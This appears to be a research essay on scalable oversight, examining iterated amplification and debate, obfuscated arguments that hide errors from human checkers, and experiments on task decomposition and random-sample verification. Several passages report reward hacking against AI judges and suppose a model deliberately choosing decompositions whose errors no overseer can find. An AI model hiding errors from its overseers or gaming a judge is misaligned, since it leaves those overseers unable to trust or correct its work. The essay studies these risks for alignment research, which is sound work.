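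### A wrong tree and a wrong shortcut

Amplification and debate can be thought of as two ways of speeding up a very large computation in which people work through every branch of an implicit tree. Amplification replaces most of the branches with a trained model, while debate has people look at one path and relies on the debaters to choose it well. We can trust the result only if the full computation gives acceptable answers despite the mistakes that the people in it will make, and training produces something that behaves like that computation.

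The full computation can be wrong even if the model answers every question correctly, because the person may break the problem down badly. Suppose the person believes that a number is prime whenever 2, 3, 5 and 7 all fail to divide it. This works for every number from 11 up to 120, so they may never have had reason to doubt it. For 143, which is 11 × 13, they ask four questions, get four correct answers and conclude that it is prime. A better model wouldn't help, since the model made no mistake. Unpacking the tree wouldn't help either, because the mistake is in the person's own reasoning. A bias that everyone in the tree shares, such as a habit of rating pleasant claims as more probable than unpleasant ones, would cause the same problem.

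In the case of the 1,024 ranges, the error is a wrong shortcut. The full tree, HCH, is an imagined tree of people consulting people, and it gives the right answer. It would assign a person to each division, one of them would find the factor, and the result would be passed back to the top. The trained model departs from this because it has to answer for a whole branch at once and has no quick way to do so.

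Such gaps can occur wherever the model's reasoning, like that of the human experts in debate, doesn't match the steps that people can follow. The model determines that N is composite using a test that doesn't involve ranges, so its ability to answer the original question doesn't help it answer a question about range 517.

Both of these differ from an ordinary slip. A model that can do long division might still occasionally say that 11 doesn't divide 143. If the person asks again, or takes a vote among several attempts, the error will usually disappear. Neither method fixes the error with the ranges, because "no" is the best answer the model has and it gives that answer every time.

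The distinction affects what an experiment can show. When a team of people splits up a hard problem and answers every question themselves, down to the leaves, the result is evidence about the tree, and so about whether the factored cognition hypothesis is true. It is not evidence about shortcuts, because nobody took any. To test shortcuts, experimenters need a model to answer questions in the middle of the tree, and they need some other way to find out what answers the full tree would have produced.

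### Without an opponent

In a debate about the same number, the honest debater would know that one of the 1,024 answers is wrong but not which one, as in the splits that *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes. That isn't enough to win the debate, but the judge at least hears that someone disputes the answer and can ask why.

No one in an amplification step has the job of objecting. The model would have disagreed with the conclusion if asked, but it was only asked about single ranges. Developers could add a check by also asking the model the original question and comparing the two answers. For N, this would expose the conflict, but developers still wouldn't know which answer to believe. Amplification is supposed to produce better answers than the model gives directly, so on a hard question a disagreement may be a sign that the method is working.

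Debate and amplification also differ in who has to find the split. Debaters bring their own arguments, so if the honest one knows about the quick test, the judge will hear about it. The judge can then compare that argument with the one about ranges, which may be much easier than coming up with either. In amplification, the person has to think of a suitable split, with whatever help they know to ask for. In the ideal case, debate is therefore close to amplification plus a source that gives everyone in the tree a good split for their question. HCH could do without such a source by trying every possible split, but no trained model could imitate a search that large.

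A good split does exist for N. The person could ask for the remainder of 2^(N−1) when divided by N and work it out by repeated squaring, much as the toy task with 64 items builds 32 shuffles out of two sets of 16. This takes about 2,000 squarings for a number of 600 digits. The model can do each squaring reliably, and a person could check any of them by long multiplication and division, though checking one by hand would take weeks. The same question therefore has one tree with a few thousand steps and another with more than 10²⁹⁹ leaves, and the person in the example picked the second because it was the only one they could think of.

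A debater who wants to mislead will look for a decomposition that hides an error, and Barnes and Christiano found that people could learn to do this. The person in an amplification step, by contrast, wants the right answer.

### Would bad splits arise only by chance?

Shah wrote that the decomposition "happens to be" obfuscated, which suggests an objection. If nobody is searching for bad decompositions, they will occur only by accident, so a problem that is serious for debate might be minor for amplification.

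Barnes gives some support to this in *All of Beth Barnes's Comments + Replies*. An obfuscated argument must spread the probability of error over many different leaves, which is a demanding condition. It is easy to meet with prime factors, but she finds it plausible that in many other cases it is hard, and that people could know it is hard. If so, people could work out when obfuscated arguments can exist and be careful in those cases.

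Irving replied that weak cases are probably common. Whenever someone asks for the best of something, a model may give the best answer it has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Most of these cases can be remedied by giving one side more resources to see whether the answer changes. For example, a model that has looked for the cheapest hotel room on ten websites may find a cheaper one on the eleventh. Finding a prime factor is different because the gap between having nothing and having the factor is extremely wide. Doubling the computing time would not change the model's answers about the ranges. Irving thinks it remains to be shown that such wide gaps occur only together with some extra structure that a method could exploit, and nobody in the exchange claimed to have shown this.

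Even if bad splits are rare, a large tree has many places for one to occur. A tree with three sub-questions per question and ten levels of splitting contains 29,524 splits. If one split in 10,000 were obfuscated, independently of the others, the tree would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The rate is invented, and many bad splits would do no damage because the answer at the top doesn't depend on them. The calculation only shows that obfuscated splits would have to be much rarer than one in 10,000 for a tree of this size to be likely to contain none.

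Obfuscated decompositions may not be rare, either. People who want to know whether something exists naturally ask about each place it could be. OpenAI's example of defending a network has this form, with one question about attacks on the servers and another about attacks on the routers. Such a split is harmless as long as the model can answer each question. It becomes an obfuscated decomposition when the model can determine that the thing exists but not where it is, which is fairly common. For example, a doctor may be sure from a blood test that a patient has an infection before anyone knows which organ it is in. This argument relies on what ordinary splits look like, and a count of how often they go wrong would be stronger evidence.

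The other reply to the objection is that models may not always learn to split questions by imitating a person. In the 2018 design they do, so they should pick bad splits about as often as the person does, and the objection holds for that design. But the person's splits may not be good enough for very hard questions, and developers will be tempted to let a model propose better ones. They would then need to reward the model for splits that lead to good answers. When nobody can check the answers, a good answer would in practice mean one that looks good to the people in charge.

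Barnes and Christiano argue that when a model is trained without a ground truth, any incentive is likely to favour the answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors over the one the model believes is best. The same pressure should apply to decompositions. Suppose a model can split a question in several ways that lead to different conclusions, and supervisors reward the conclusion they find most convincing. If that conclusion is false, they will reject a split with a mistake they can see but may reward one with a mistake nobody can find. Over many questions, this would select for obfuscated decompositions even if the model didn't intend to produce them. A model with aims of its own could choose them on purpose, and amplification would then have an adversary but no opponent to challenge it.

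Extending this point from answers to decompositions is an inference. The debate experiments don't test it, because people wrote the arguments and were told which side to defend. I would put more weight on this inference the further developers move from training by imitation towards rewarding results.

### How large an implicit tree can be

In November 2021, a reader of Christiano's essays on iterated amplification asked whether anyone was still pursuing the method. Christiano replied that he still considered it a plausible way to train superhuman systems, although nobody had fully worked it out. He added that he had written about some of its limits before 2018, but couldn't tell then whether they would require a fundamental change or only adjustments.

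These limits led him to imitative generalisation, another name for learning the prior. It rests on very similar assumptions, and he expected HCH to bound its capabilities in much the same way. He also mentioned recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a model's actions afterwards by their consequences. The model can then act on intuitions that no person could have followed in advance. This raises a new safety concern, because a collection of weaker models has to control a stronger one.

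One limit he listed concerns the size of the implicit tree, and he compared it with the limit that obfuscated arguments place on debate. He wrote that, roughly speaking, such trees can still be arbitrarily big relative to the overseer, but their size now seems to be "bounded by the capability of your models". Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar view of debate in 2020, that the arguments people can verify may have to be small relative to the computation used during training.

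The two trees for N fall on either side of this bound. Few people would work through 2,000 squarings of 600-digit numbers, but a model can do them all, so a person can rely on the result without doing the work. The tree of divisions is too big for the model as well as the person, so the model's answer is a guess about the tree, not a summary of it.

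## What experiments with split-up tasks have shown

Researchers have been testing split-up tasks since 2018, with programs, people and language models doing the splitting. A test can reveal an obfuscated decomposition only if the split includes a question the model can't answer, the experimenters know the right answer to the original question, and someone searches for the wrong sub-answer and fails to find it. No experiment so far appears to have met all of these conditions, mostly because the people who ran them were studying other questions. Their results show how ordinary errors pass from sub-answers to the final answer, and a few come close to an obfuscated decomposition.

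### Splits known to be good

Christiano and colleagues wrote the splitting programs for their five toy tasks by hand and knew that the splits worked. The programs could also look up single facts about each problem, and the answers were always correct. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples.

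One of the tasks has the same form as the search for a factor in 1,024 ranges. The model receives a function that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and has to add up the values for all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*. The program replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, gets the model's sum for each new pattern, and adds the two sums. This split covers every place where a value could be. The model can learn to answer every sub-question because there are only 64 strings and it reads the whole function before it answers, which would be impossible with 2³⁰⁰ inputs.

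The experimenters knew the correct answers, so a bad split would have shown up as low accuracy on their test questions. The training procedure would not have detected it, because it moved on to harder problems whenever the model could predict at least 85% of the assembled answers in its own training data, whether or not those answers were correct. A model that had learned to call every large number prime would easily pass that check.

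The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 arithmetic that it couldn't do in one go. In the first test, the model saw ten worked examples and then had to evaluate expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 from the inside out.

| Levels of nesting | Correct, step by step | Correct, answered directly | Reported mistake rate | Malformed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 34% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 39% | 4.4% | 59% | 26% |
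| 3 | 17% | 1.6% | 80% | 46% |

Splitting the task helped at every level, but mistakes increased quickly with depth. EleutherAI defines the mistake rate as the share of individual steps that are wrong. The reported rates are so close to 100% minus the accuracy that they may instead be the share of wrong answers, so I wouldn't use them to estimate how reliable a single step was.

In the second, branching test, each function used two values of the function below it, and GPT-3 had to work out which values it needed, ask for them and combine them. It got 22% right at the first level, 5.7% at the second and 0.9% at the third. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, since one of its worked examples gives 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as "35 + 38 = 76", when the products are 32 and 44. On harder word problems with five options each, the model scored between 21% and 22.5%, barely above guessing, with or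 without worked solutions. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps were still too large for the model.

That last result does involve steps beyond the model's ability, because GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic. But the failure was obvious, anyone could have found the wrong step by checking the arithmetic by hand, and a better model would fix the problem.

### Valid arguments that judges rejected

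*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge estimated how likely the conclusion of their step was to be true. If the judges found any step weak, the claim counted as false.

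The analysis covers 2,722 judgements on 49 reviews, with 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and with some other settings only 60% of the accepted claims were true. One level of argument did about as well as two.

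To examine the errors, Ought used a simpler cut-off. With it, the method rejected 12 true claims and accepted 9 false ones. Six of the rejected claims had ambiguous or indirect evidence. In one review, for example, a paragraph about a woman worn down by rude strangers amounts to praise for the film, but no single sentence in it praises anything, so a few short quotations can't convey the praise. Mistakes by the expert who built the tree also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

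Larger trees might leave room for such evidence, as Ought hoped, but they also give judges more chances to reject a sound step. If judges accept each sound step 95% of the time, independently, they accept all of a valid four-step argument 81% of the time and all of a valid twenty-step argument only 36% of the time.

In eight of the nine false claims that got through, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims were that the review stresses the film's politics, stresses its criticism of Chinese communism, describes its politically charged reception, and welcomes its spread despite the ban. Together they sound like enough to support the claim. The second expert couldn't point out the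 missing evidence, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and quoting the review can't show that something is missing from it.

This resembles the case of the honest debater who can't convince the judge, except that the expert here could have named the faulty step in one sentence if the rules had allowed it. The trees averaged about four steps, and people judged every step, so the experiment could not have revealed a model's wrong shortcut.

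### Good parts and a worse whole

OpenAI tried the idea on a realistic task the following year. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could read only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into pieces and the model summarised them. The model then summarised groups of summaries, and so on until one was left. People trained the model by writing or comparing summaries at each level. They judged a summary only against the model's direct input, which above the lowest level was other summaries and not the book. Reading a whole book for each judgement would have cost more than fifty times as much.

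For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model earned a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average it did much worse than the human readers. People who had read the whole book also rated its summaries significantly lower than people who checked one step at a time rated the summaries from any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate at each level.

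In one error, the model summarised a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal. It saw only a short passage in which a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance. A rater who compares the summary with the same passage has no reason to object, so the mistake is carried into the next level up.

This has much in common with an obfuscated decomposition. The material supplied doesn't answer the sub-question, so the model gives the most likely answer, and the result passes every check. But anyone who reads the rest of the chapter can find the mistake in minutes. It stays hidden only because of the rule about what raters look at. Wu and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that people can trace a statement down the tree to the original text. This is possible because the program kept every summary. The team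 didn't carry out distillation, and if they had, there would have been nothing to trace.

More training higher up the tree didn't remove the errors. A model trained on the whole tree did no better than one trained on the first branch, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 Anthropic paper by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, tested whether splitting questions makes a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that the reasoning actually determines the answer. The experiment used 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the paper's example, the question of whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch is split into what kind of dog he is, how big such dogs are and how big a pouch is. The model either reasoned in one go, wrote and answered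 sub-questions in one continuous text, or answered each sub-question separately without seeing the original question.

| | Reasoning in one go | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy after a misleading cue (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

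Answering sub-questions separately lowered accuracy by about four points but made the final answer depend more on what the model had written. Radhakrishnan and colleagues see that as progress, because reasoning is worth checking only if it affects the answer. The drawback for amplification is that mistakes also affect the answer more often. A planted mistake changed the final answer a third of the time with separate sub-questions, compared with a tenth of the time with ordinary reasoning. The person who combines the sub-answers in an amplification step is supposed to rely on them, and so will also rely on the wrong ones.

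The measurement covers mistakes that the experimenters inserted, so it doesn't show how often the model's own sub-answers were wrong. Most of the sub-questions would also have been about simple facts that anybody can look up, like the size of a Great Dane.

### Models that call themselves

In the newer systems, the model decides how to split the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text outside the model and tell the model how long it is and how it begins. The model then writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model to answer a question about each piece, and combines the answers. The model that wrote the program sees only the start of what the program prints, so it may never read most of these answers. In the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote the programs and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the questions.

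| Task | GPT-5 alone | Program, no sub-calls | One level of calls | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and counting many entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

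These are large gains, and on the task with pairs each extra level helped. But the scores are only for final answers, so when the system miscounts the entries, they don't show whether a sub-call mislabelled some or the program added them up wrongly.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 records of a larger model splitting up tasks, which improved the small model's results by a median of 28%. This corresponds to training H′ in the 2018 design, except that the small model learns how to split tasks from another model instead of a person.

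A reproduction with other models, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), went less well. Accuracy fell when sub-calls could make further sub-calls, and a single query could take more than twelve minutes. The raw logs also contained a strange error on a task that asks for one fact hidden in a long irrelevant text. The sub-calls led the model to supply mathematical and physical constants it remembered from training instead of searching the text. These wrong answers were passed upwards without a warning, and a real constant may well look plausible to whatever reads it next. Still, a person who read the logs spotted the problem, and searching the text for the constant would show whether it was there.

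The design of these systems makes such errors harder for the calling model to catch. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a sub-call returns only its answer, not its working, to the model that made it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that mistakes in sub-tasks may corrupt the final answer, especially in deep trees, but argues that one long chain of reasoning carries the same risk. It treats the loss of the working as partial protection, because confused reasoning in one branch can't mislead the others. This helps when the sub-call still reaches the right answer, but when the answer is wrong, the calling model lacks the working that might have revealed the error.

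*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring how errors get passed on, although it uses chains of tool calls rather than trees. The model worked from its own earlier outputs in one condition and from correct replacements in the other. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, accuracy began at 70% in both. As the chains grew longer, it fell to 54% with correct inputs and to 17% with the model's own outputs. Most of the loss therefore came from inherited errors rather than the growing length of the text.

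None of the models tested ever got a step right after getting the previous one wrong. This may be partly due to how the chains work, since a calculation that starts from a wrong value rarely ends at the right one. The experiment doesn't involve obfuscation, because the experimenters could work out the correct output of every call, but its comparison of inherited and corrected inputs would be very useful in one that did.

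### Rewarding what convinces a judge

Recent experiments support part of the worry that rewarding convincing answers would select for hidden errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) describes models trained on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. The experimenters knew the right answers but didn't use them for the rewards. When a single model trained on the judge's verdicts, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this effect.

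In July 2026, another group reported more mixed results from debates about competition mathematics. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training, even with a weak judge. But the critic models learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotional terms, and the judge increasingly sided with them. The group had run few repetitions and described the results as preliminary.

Training can pull a judge's verdict away from the truth, in either direction. No one has tested whether it would also favour errors that nobody can locate. The critics in the July experiments won through tone, which a stronger judge resisted for longer. A solution to a competition problem is also short enough to check line by line.

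### Does the problem matter in practice?

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, answered the objection about obfuscated arguments in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He bases much of his case on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, two committees reviewing papers for a machine learning conference agreed on 77% of decisions, although reviewing a paper took around 12 hours and writing one took perhaps 1,000 hours. He concedes that the principle fails for some tasks and that inputs designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate.

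On prime numbers, Leike replies that a model can explain to people how a fast primality test works. The harder case is a model with a reliable intuition that it can't justify, because evaluators would have to reject its work even when it is correct. In the terms used for debate, this keeps soundness but gives up some completeness. He thinks that loss could be tolerable if the goal is only to get help with alignment research.

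Leike's team also compared how well a model could tell good answers from flawed ones with how well it could point out the flaws. A model that knew N was composite but couldn't say which of the 1,024 answers was wrong would do well on the first task and badly on the second. The gap between the two was surprisingly small, and the team struggled to find a clean example of a large one, even in code it had prepared for the purpose. But the gap didn't shrink as models grew, which Leike found worrying.

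This evidence is more direct than most of the work on decomposition, but it dates from 2022 and concerns flaws in finished answers, not errors hidden in a tree too large to search. His defence also covers recursive reward modelling. He says himself that the version of amplification based on imitation and factored cognition makes little use of the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. If he is right, his argument does little to support that version.

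Christiano said in 2023 that debate or amplification was unlikely to scale up indefinitely without major conceptual progress, and he called obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle. But he saw little indication that they were a practical problem for aligning modestly superhuman systems. He said research on splitting up tasks and debate had mostly run into more mundane difficulties, and he regretted having worked on it as early as GPT-3.

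The two are closer than they first appear, since Leike doesn't expect recursive reward modelling to scale indefinitely either. He needs it to work until models can do much of the alignment research. We don't know whether trouble will start before then, and nobody has measured where it starts.

The absence of visible problems is also weak evidence if nobody has looked for them properly. In a 2025 discussion of new debate methods, one researcher wrote that experiments since 2020, on debate and on other methods, had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, and that too little empirical work had got into the details as a result. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply and a demanding standard, such as reaching the right answer with very high reliability. Testing instead for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline takes many examples,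 so each one has to be cheap and therefore shallow. The 2019 physics debates used the more demanding standard, which is partly why they revealed the problem.

Some arithmetic supports the criticism. Suppose, as a made-up rate, that one question in a hundred leads to an obfuscated split. Anthropic's 1,200 questions would then include about 12 such cases, mixed in with roughly 218 wrong answers from the method with separate sub-questions. Someone would have to read those failures one by one to notice that a dozen were different. A set of 49 trees like Ought's would have a 61% chance of containing none. The rate would have to be much higher for the problem to be noticeable in an average score.

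### What an adequate experiment would need

Experimenters first need a question whose answer they know for a reason unavailable to the model. They can easily create one by multiplying two large primes to get N. They then know which of the 1,024 ranges contains a factor and can mark every sub-answer. They can also test two splits of the same question, one into ranges and one into repeated squarings.

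The model should answer the original question directly before anyone splits it. Otherwise, a wrong assembled answer could just mean that the question was too hard. The experimenters should look for cases where the model is right on its own but the answer a person assembles from its sub-answers is wrong. They should then replace the sub-answers with correct ones, as in the study of tool calls. If the assembled answer becomes right, the tree was sound and the model's shortcut caused the error. If it stays wrong, the person split the question badly or combined the answers badly.

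The experimenters should vary N to see whether the assembled answers get worse once the ranges are too large to search, while accuracy on randomly chosen ranges stays nearly perfect. Running several rounds of distillation would show whether the next model loses answers that the previous one had. The experiment would not be expensive with today's models, and it could prove the account of the mechanism wrong.

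An experiment that splits a primality question into ranges wouldn't tell us how often bad decompositions hide wrong answers, because nobody would seriously split the question that way. To measure that, experimenters should have people who don't know the experiment's purpose choose their own splits for ordinary work, such as deciding whether a large program contains a planted fault. One suggestion from the 2025 discussion is a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which the debaters see the proof but the judge doesn't. The answer is known, but the debaters have to rely on a sense of what makes a proof natural, and that kind of judgement is hard to break into steps.

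Experimenters should also give trained people several hours, the full record of sub-questions and help from the model, and count how often they find the wrong sub-answer. An error that they find in ten minutes, like the one about the proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, shows that the checks need to be better. An error is obfuscated when people are told that it exists and still can't find it.

Finally, the experimenters should compare a model that imitates how people split questions with one rewarded when its splits convince a judge. If hidden errors are much more common with the rewarded model, developers would have a reason to keep training by imitation even where rewards give better scores.

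## When a large tree of answers can be trusted

Nobody can unpack a tree with more than 10²⁹⁹ leaves, and few people would want to unpack one with several thousand, but people can still check a random sample of either. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano proposed a criterion for when a sample is enough. People can trust an argument if it is small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws. They proposed this mainly for debate, but it applies equally to the implicit tree in amplification.

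### Checking a random sample

Suppose a tree has n leaves and exactly one is false. A person picks m different leaves at random and judges each correctly. Because the choice is random, the chance of finding the false leaf is m/n. With 1,024 leaves and 50 checks, the chance is 50/1,024, or about 5%.

If k leaves are false, the chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − k/n)^m, as long as m is small compared with n. The exact figures for 1,024 leaves are:

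| False leaves | Chance that 50 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 973 |
| 10 | 40% | 264 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 29 |

If a conclusion can only be wrong when many leaves are wrong, someone can test it by checking a small random sample of leaves. If one false leaf can overturn it, they have to check nearly all of them. The difference in the number of checks grows with the tree. When about a tenth of the leaves are false, 30 random checks will usually find one, whatever the size of the tree. But if only one leaf in a tree of 59,049 is false, 50 checks would find it less than 0.1% of the time.

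These figures assume that the person never objects to a sound leaf. If they wrongly object to 1% of sound leaves, 50 checks will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, which is eight times the chance of finding the one real error. Rechecking each objection would help only if the person can tell, by looking more closely, whether the leaf is sound.

A 5% chance of finding an error may still be useful in training, where the same kind of error recurs. In 1,000 trees with one false leaf each, 50 checks per tree would expose about 49 of the false leaves. In debate, developers could make up for the low rate by penalising a dishonest debater heavily whenever someone catches it. Amplification by imitation has no such penalty. Developers could correct the 49 wrong answers they found, but the other 951 would still go into the training data.

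The person also has to check leaves, because they can't judge the answers higher in the tree. In the tree of divisions for the 600-digit number N, checking a random leaf would expose the error less than once in 10²⁹⁹ attempts.

### Letting a second model search

A person may have time for 50 checks, but a model might be able to check every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, built a form of debate around this possibility. It has three stages:

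1. Model A carries out the whole task and writes down every step. Wherever the task calls for human judgement, A predicts what a person would say.
2. Model B goes through the transcript and points to one step that it claims is wrong.
3. A person judges that step alone. If the step is right, A wins, and otherwise B wins.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the results. A lists every study and explains why it was included or excluded. If B objects that A was wrong to exclude a particular study, the person only has to decide whether that study has the flaw A described.

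Let T be the number of steps in the task. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, so debating takes only slightly more work than doing the task. In the simplest version, the human judge makes at most one judgement, however large T is. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. Within this model, refuting a lie is easier than telling one, since the honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

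The guarantee holds because B can see every step and judge each one separately, so B reads from the top until it reaches a wrong one. This works whether the transcript contains one error or a thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind cases where a single error matters. Their motivating example is a legal contract, and misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

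The tree of about 2,000 squarings for N is small by this standard, because the models can read all of it. A person would have to check only a squaring that B disputed.

The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation built from s elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. These bits identify the operation B disputes and give the values A claimed for its two inputs and its result. For a trillion operations, the judge reads at most 43 bits. But A still has to write out a trillion results, and the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

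### What the guarantee costs

People don't always agree on whether a study is flawed, so the 2023 work includes a version for uncertain judgements. A might state that three-quarters of people would call the study flawed. If B disputes this, the judge puts the question to a sample of people, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

The number of judgements is still independent of T if small shifts in individual judgements can have only a limited effect on the final answer, but it can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and a sensitivity of 1, settling one dispute would take around 20 million judgements. Those constants were chosen for the proof and aren't a recommendation for practice. The more lasting problem is that the number grows with the square of the sensitivity. In the worst case, sensitivity is proportional to T, and the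 method saves nothing. So a task whose answer is sensitive to small shifts in many uncertain judgements still takes many judgements to check, even when every step is written down.

The method also requires a transcript that a person could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that such a transcript should exist for any AI reasoning. It relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the widely held view that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, so it should be possible to rewrite the model's reasoning in steps that people can judge, with at most a polynomial increase in length.

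A transcript that is "only polynomially longer" can still be far too long. If the model reaches its answer in a million steps and the human-checkable transcript takes the square of that, the transcript is a trillion steps long. At 50,000 steps per dollar, the model's own reasoning costs $20 and the transcript costs $20 million. B then has to read it. The person still makes only one judgement, but developers pay this cost for every question they train on.

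*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a rule of thumb that a model learned from its training data, where a justification that humans can check might be about as long as the whole training set.

Having A write only a short outline and then expand whichever step B disputes would save money, but this fails when an argument is obfuscated, because B can't tell which step is wrong before seeing the details. In slides for a talk on the 2023 work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list obfuscated arguments as a problem for future research.

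### Arguments that can survive errors

People might still be able to trust a tree that is too large to search if a few errors wouldn't change its conclusion. Whether a few errors would change it depends on how the tree combines its answers.

If a chain of reasoning is right only when all n of its steps are right, and each step independently has probability e of being wrong, then the chain is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a chain of 100 steps is right 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps is right about once in 23,000 attempts. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises the longer chain's success rate to 37%, so a chain ten times as long needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to be equally reliable.

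Evidence can also add up instead of forming a chain. Suppose a town wants to know whether its buses usually run late, and 101 passengers each judge from their own journeys, with an independent 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time, although about 30 passengers will be wrong. A chain of 101 steps, each 99% reliable, would be right only 36% of the time. Each passenger is much less reliable than a step in the chain, but the conclusion doesn't depend on any one passenger.

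*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) makes this idea precise and uses it to remove the need for a second debater. It calls a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers it relies on are wrong. A single model writes out all the questions and answers and commits to them with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't change them later. It also proves that the conclusion follows from them. The judge then checks 2/ε answers chosen at random. If more than a fraction ε of all the answers are wrong, the chance that the judge finds no error is at most 1/e², or about 14%, and further checks reduce it quickly.

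If a computation can tolerate errors in 5% of its answers, 40 checks are enough, however many answers there are. The split of N into 1,024 ranges can't tolerate even one error, so the formula would give at least 2,048 checks, twice as many as there are questions. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier proof that no method of this kind can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer.

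Researchers disagree about how many real tasks are robust. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small enough nor robust enough to check in this way. Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that wasn't robust to them wouldn't mean much. That is a good reason to want robust arguments, but it doesn't show that real tasks have them. In Chen and colleagues' own opening example, one bad passage is enough to make a long legal contract bad. They leave open which realistic tasks meet their condition, and neither group has counted how many do.

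Chen and colleagues also suggest making fragile tasks robust by adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. The person in an amplification step could do this easily, since they can ask the model the same sub-question as many times as they like.

### Repeating and voting

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from components that sometimes fail. The machine does each operation several times and passes the majority result on to the next operation. If each of three copies of an operation fails 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. A vote among three such groups reduces the error rate to about one in four million. The parts that count the votes can fail too, so the machine has to keep voting throughout the computation, and the method works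 only if the components are reliable enough.

In 2016, Christiano proposed something similar for iterated amplification, called reliability amplification. He worried that each amplification step would make failures more common. If an answer relies on ten calls to a model and each call has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the answer has nearly a 10% chance of relying on at least one bad call. After a few rounds of training on such answers, failure could become almost certain.

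His remedy is to run three copies of the model, let them discuss the question and have each propose an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system chooses at random among those with the most votes. If one copy fails, the other two can outvote it. The system is in serious trouble only if two fail together. If each copy fails 1% of the time, that happens about 0.03% of the time.

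Christiano noted several reasons this is harder than voting on arithmetic. A question may have 99 good answers and one bad one, and if each copy picks at random, the good copies may never agree. In a task with many steps, the copies may have different plans, so choosing one copy's first move can leave the others unable to continue. A faulty copy that is much cleverer than the rest could also persuade them. Discussion takes time that the copies would otherwise spend on the question, so each round trades some capability for reliability.

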